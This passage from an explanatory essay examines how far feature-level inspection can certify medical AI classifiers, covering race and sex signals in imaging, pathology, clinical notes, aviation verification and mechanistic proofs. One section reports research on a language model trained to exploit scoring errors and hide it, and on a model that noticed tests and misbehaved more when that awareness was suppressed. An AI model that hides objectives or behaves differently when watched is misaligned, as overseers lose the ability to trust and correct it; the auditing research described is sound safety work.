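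If the company expected a sensitivity of 90% for every finding and wanted to measure each to within 3 percentage points, it would need 384 positive cases for each of the 182 findings, or about 70,000. One scan can show several findings, so the number of scans could be much smaller, but some findings are rare, and collecting enough cases of those could still take many scans. With 182 separate 95% confidence intervals, on average about nine would miss the true value by chance.

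According to the company, a doctor still reviews every scan in full and remains responsible for the diagnosis. That may reduce the harm from an error, but the announcement includes no data on how well doctors perform with the software and no claim about what the network has learned to detect. A hospital that wanted to rely on the certificate would do better to ask for the error rate for each finding, with its confidence interval and the sites and scanners the test data came from, than for heatmaps.

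## How inspection fares in other specialties and industries

Mammography is a favourable setting for feature-level inspection. Radiologists had agreed on a vocabulary for mammograms long before Wu and colleagues asked specialists to name a network's units, and the specialists could see what they were naming. How well inspection works elsewhere depends largely on whether the field has an agreed vocabulary for the features, whether experts can see the signal, whether an experiment can check a feature's role, and whether the network is small enough to examine whole.

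### Race in X-rays

Radiologists don't believe they can see a patient's race in an X-ray, so they have no vocabulary for it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. For chest X-rays and CT, it stayed high at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

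The group then looked for the feature responsible by trying to predict race from other facts about the patient and by removing information from the images.

| What the model received | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays without the brightest pixels, such as bone | 0.95–0.96 |
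| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Images with the regions highlighted by heatmaps covered | 0.67 or more |

No region was essential, and one ninth of the image was usually enough. The networks still performed well when the group filtered out everything except fine texture, leaving images that the group's radiologists couldn't recognise as X-rays. After training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was only 0.75, which fits less well with the group's view that disease doesn't explain the signal. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could also lower performance.

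Later work suggests that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take and process the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) states this in its title, and *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the signal was in the grey levels rather than the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that the number of pixels at each grey level was enough to identify race. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well but race poorly, apparently through known confounders.

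All of these networks were trained to predict race. A reviewer needs to know whether a network trained only to diagnose disease also encodes race, and whether its diagnoses depend on that information. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the 2022 study, reports a test of the first question, in which a probe of a network trained to detect disease predicted race with an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients.

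Sutariya and Petersen repeated this kind of test under tighter conditions, using only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and a test set with similar numbers of each disease in each racial group. The AUROC fell to 0.64 at the training hospital and 0.62 at another. They also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that disease classifiers encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. Much of the encoding may therefore be a by-product of general image processing, which would make it weak evidence that the classifiers use race in diagnosis.

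Researchers can compare a model's errors between groups without finding the feature that causes them. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. No model's AUROC showed a statistically significant difference between racial groups within either hospital. But the share of healthy patients whom the models called ill differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 radiographs, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

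Both results can be true if one group's scores are higher overall. Adding 0.1 to every score in a group doesn't change the ranking within that group, but it pushes more of its healthy patients over a shared threshold. The pattern also appeared in models built on a network with random weights, so it doesn't require a network that has learned to recognise race. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model.

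Shortcuts could still play a larger role, however. MIT News (2024) describes a study in which the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in performance between groups. This correlation across models doesn't show which feature caused any particular error. A reviewer can measure the gaps directly, but a specialist asked to name the models' units would not recognise anything in them.

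### Sex in retinal photographs

Predicting sex from retinal photographs was at first a similar puzzle, but researchers have made some progress in identifying the visible differences between male and female retinas. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could predict sex from a retinal photograph with an AUROC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in their letter *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

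Replications a year later reported lower figures. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.93. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that this network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 images from a mixed clinical population and reported 0.80.

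The review also reports that Korot and colleagues' network relied on the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, while Munk and colleagues' analysis pointed to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The networks may have learned different cues, or the methods used to locate the cues may have been unreliable.

Another group started from anatomy that ophthalmologists could already measure, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a simple weighted combination of these measurements predicted the sex of young adults with an AUROC of 0.779. On average, women had a more oval disc, higher green and blue intensities, and one of the retinal arteries closer to the fovea.

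Measuring the right features can therefore partly reveal a signal that experts had overlooked. But 0.779 is well below the best networks' results, and the studies used different populations, so we can't tell how much of a network's signal these measurements capture. We also don't know whether the networks used these features. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature, such as the shape of the disc, while leaving everything else in the photograph the same.

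### Gene activity in tumour slides

Pathologists can see most of what they diagnose under a microscope and have agreed names for much of it. Sometimes they also have laboratory measurements of gene activity in the same tumour. *A Pathway-Structured Privileged Distillation Framework for Deployable Computational Pathology* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of evidence to build a network whose parts have biological names.

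The network has a parallel branch for each of 50 standard sets of genes that work together. During training, gene measurements guide each branch towards tissue patterns that go with its set. Afterwards the network needs only the slide. Among other tasks, it predicted the result of Oncotype DX, a 21-gene test that helps doctors choose treatment for breast cancer, with an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.81 at two outside centres.

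The group also had a senior clinician audit some of these predictions. They chose representative correct and failed cases, picked the most influential branches, and extracted the tissue patches those branches weighted most heavily. ChatGPT wrote a summary of the patches. The clinician then checked the summary against the images for accuracy, visual support, fit with the named gene set and ambiguity.

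In a correct case, the top branch was named after the G2M checkpoint, a control point in cell division. The clinician found moderate support for that name, with some ambiguity. In a failed case, several of the highest-weighted patches showed background or almost blank tissue. This is useful because a hospital could check the software that selects the tissue.

The audit is weak evidence for a certificate. One clinician judged selected cases, and Guo and colleagues report no control in which the clinician saw patches from a randomly chosen branch presented under the same name. They call the images hypothesis-generating and say the images do not directly validate the activity of the gene sets.

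The gene measurements provide a stronger test of the names. Guo and colleagues compared how much each gene set's measured activity mattered for the prediction with how much the matching branch's weight mattered. The two agreed only partly, which the group expected because a slide can't show everything genes do. A reviewer should therefore not read "G2M checkpoint" as a measurement of cell division, even though the training procedure assigned the name deliberately.

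### Formatting in clinical notes

Experiments are easier with text because anyone can read a suspicious cue and delete it. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) studied models that use hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. Such models can rely on templates, separators and standard phrases that contain no information about the patient. The dataset had 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them from patients who died.

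Mu and Chen used sparse autoencoders to split the models' activations into features. Another language model labelled each feature three times, based on the ten passages that activated it most. If it labelled a feature all three times as a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality, Mu and Chen subtracted that feature from the activations while training the original model further.

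Suppressing these features raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858 in one configuration. Deleting the artefacts from the text before training raised it almost as much, to 0.855. This simpler method was less consistent in other configurations, and in one it slightly lowered the AUROC while suppressing the features raised it. In a control experiment, suppressing the same number of features related to mortality made the model worse, which is fairly good evidence that the labels separated useful features from useless ones.

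The result is weaker evidence that the models had relied on shortcuts. A shortcut predicts the label at the training hospital, so removing it should normally lower performance there, as removing the marker would in the toy network. Here the AUROC rose on new patients from the same institution. The artefacts may have been mostly noise that made training harder. Mu and Chen did not test the models at another hospital.

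Physicians can disagree about what to name a feature even when the model reads text. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might call it a heart attack and another unstable angina. Metzger and colleagues consider sparse autoencoders useful for auditing a model after training but not for clinical validation.

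### Hidden objectives in language models

General-purpose language models have no equivalent of BI-RADS, and their behaviour varies far more than a diagnosis does. But researchers have run the blind test that medical imaging lacks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who hadn't been told the objective to find it.

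Three teams succeeded within three days, using methods that included sparse-autoencoder features, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, failed. Access to a model's internals and data therefore seems valuable, but this result doesn't show how much the features contributed. All four teams examined the same model, so a success rate of three in four is weak evidence of how often teams would find other flaws.

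Anthropic later gave the task to software agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Tools that read internal features sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that only question the model.

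Developers use internal features for narrower claims too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report from September 2025, notes that the model's answers often mentioned that a scenario might be a test. When the company suppressed internal features associated with this and reran some of the tests, misbehaviour increased in some of them. This intervention supports the claim that the features affected the test results, but it can't establish that the model has no other hidden flaw.

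### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more than an explanation. Its March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists pilots and other staff or works with them. A developer has to specify the conditions in which the component will operate, such as the altitudes, weather and runway types for a landing camera, and use training and test data that cover them. The developer then has to estimate how well the component will perform on new data, test its stability, and verify it again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware.

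In addition to the tests, EASA asks developers to provide explanations to the engineers who investigate a fault and the crew who use the output. The developer must still address any remaining risk, for example by monitoring the component in flight. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning this kind of guidance into formal specifications. Defining a medical classifier's operating conditions in the same way would mean listing the scanners, file formats and patient groups it covers.

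Some aviation networks are small enough for formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a given range. The toy network is simple enough to verify by hand. Its score is 2 × mean opacity + 3 × mean marker − 1, and neither mean can be negative. If the mean opacity is at least 0.71, the score is at least 0.42 and the output is above 0.60. So the network calls every such patient positive, with or without a marker. No test set could prove this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

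In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check collision-avoidance networks. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a drone system that looks up its advice in a very large table. To save memory, engineers had trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scored five options, from "clear of conflict" to strong turns left or right.

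A hidden unit in these networks outputs either zero or the weighted sum it receives. Once we fix which of the two applies for every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input violates the property. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex avoids most of them by starting with no units fixed and considering a unit's two possible outputs separately only when it has to.

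The program proved, for example, that within stated input ranges, one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also found an input that made another network break a different rule. Some checks ran out of time.

These results are much stronger than a name for a unit, but they don't prove that two aircraft will never collide, which also depends on the sensors, how the drone responds and the sequence of advice over a whole encounter. The researchers also had an unusual advantage because engineers could state the correct advice in terms of distance, angle and speed.

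### Proofs that use the mechanism

Reluplex treats a network as a set of equations and doesn't require understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used their understanding of how a model works to shorten a proof of its accuracy. Their main example was a small one-layer transformer that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest.

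The network takes four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. But the researchers had found that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. So they could check how it treats each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and whether it copies each number correctly, then combine the results into a guarantee for all sets of four.

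The explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, so the proof has to assume that the unexplained parts do as much damage as possible. These worst cases add up, and a shorter proof therefore usually guarantees a lower accuracy than the network has. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The tightness of a guarantee is therefore a way to measure understanding that doesn't depend on whether a specialist finds the explanation plausible.

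Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the approach to networks with one hidden layer that carry out operations from group theory, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took about 30% of the time needed to try every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. These networks are far smaller than DenseNet-121, which has seven million weights, and their tasks have an exact right answer for every input.

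### From pixels to disease

Newer verification programs can handle much larger networks than ACAS Xu's, including some image classifiers. These programs usually prove that a classifier's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A developer might offer a hospital such a proof as evidence that a classifier is robust.

The first toy patient shows why it would not be enough. Suppose small changes to the pixels can move the mean opacity and the mean marker response by at most 0.1 each. At worst, the score could then fall from 1.0 to 0.5, giving an output of 0.62, which is still above the threshold of 0.6. The diagnosis is provably stable under these changes, but removing the marker lowers the output to 0.45 and the classifier misses the pneumonia. A network that relies heavily on a bright, obvious marker may be easier to certify in this way than one that relies on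 faint haze.

A wider range of pixel values wouldn't solve the problem. Another patient's X-ray differs from the first in almost every pixel, and a range wide enough to include both would also include images of healthy lungs, for which the answer should change. The developer would need a rule that separates the images showing pneumonia from the rest, and nobody has one.

Trying every input is also impossible. With 256 grey levels, the number of possible 224 × 224 pixel images has more than 120,000 digits, and almost all of those images look like noise. A proof based on the network's mechanism might shorten the calculation, but accuracy in medicine is an average over real patients, and a developer knows the patient population only from a sample. Even a developer who understood the network's weights perfectly would still need diagnosed cases to measure how often the mechanism gives the right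 answer.

A proof about features has the same gap. The guarantee for a mean opacity of 0.71 or more covers a unit's response, but not whether a patient with pneumonia produces that response on a new scanner. By contrast, the inputs to the collision-avoidance networks are already the physical quantities used in the safety rule, although the sensors still have to measure them correctly.

Of the fields in the table, only the two with small networks and exact rules do well on all four questions.

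| Domain | Agreed vocabulary | Experts can see the signal | Experiment can check a feature's role | Small enough to examine whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram lesions | Yes | Yes | Partly, by removing units or altering images | No |
| Race in X-rays | No | Apparently not | Hardly, because nobody can isolate the signal | No |
| Sex in retinal photographs | For some anatomy | Partly, with measurement | Partly, but realistic edits are difficult | No |
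| Tumour slides | For tissue, less so for gene activity | Often | Partly, with gene measurements as a second check | No |
| Clinical notes | For diagnoses, not for formatting | Yes, by reading | Yes, by deleting text or suppressing features | No |
| General language models | No | Sometimes | Yes, but other features may have the same effect | No |
| Collision-avoidance networks | Yes, physical quantities | Yes | Yes, and some properties have proofs | Yes |
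| Largest-of-four transformer | Yes, an exact rule | Yes | Yes, on every possible input | Yes |
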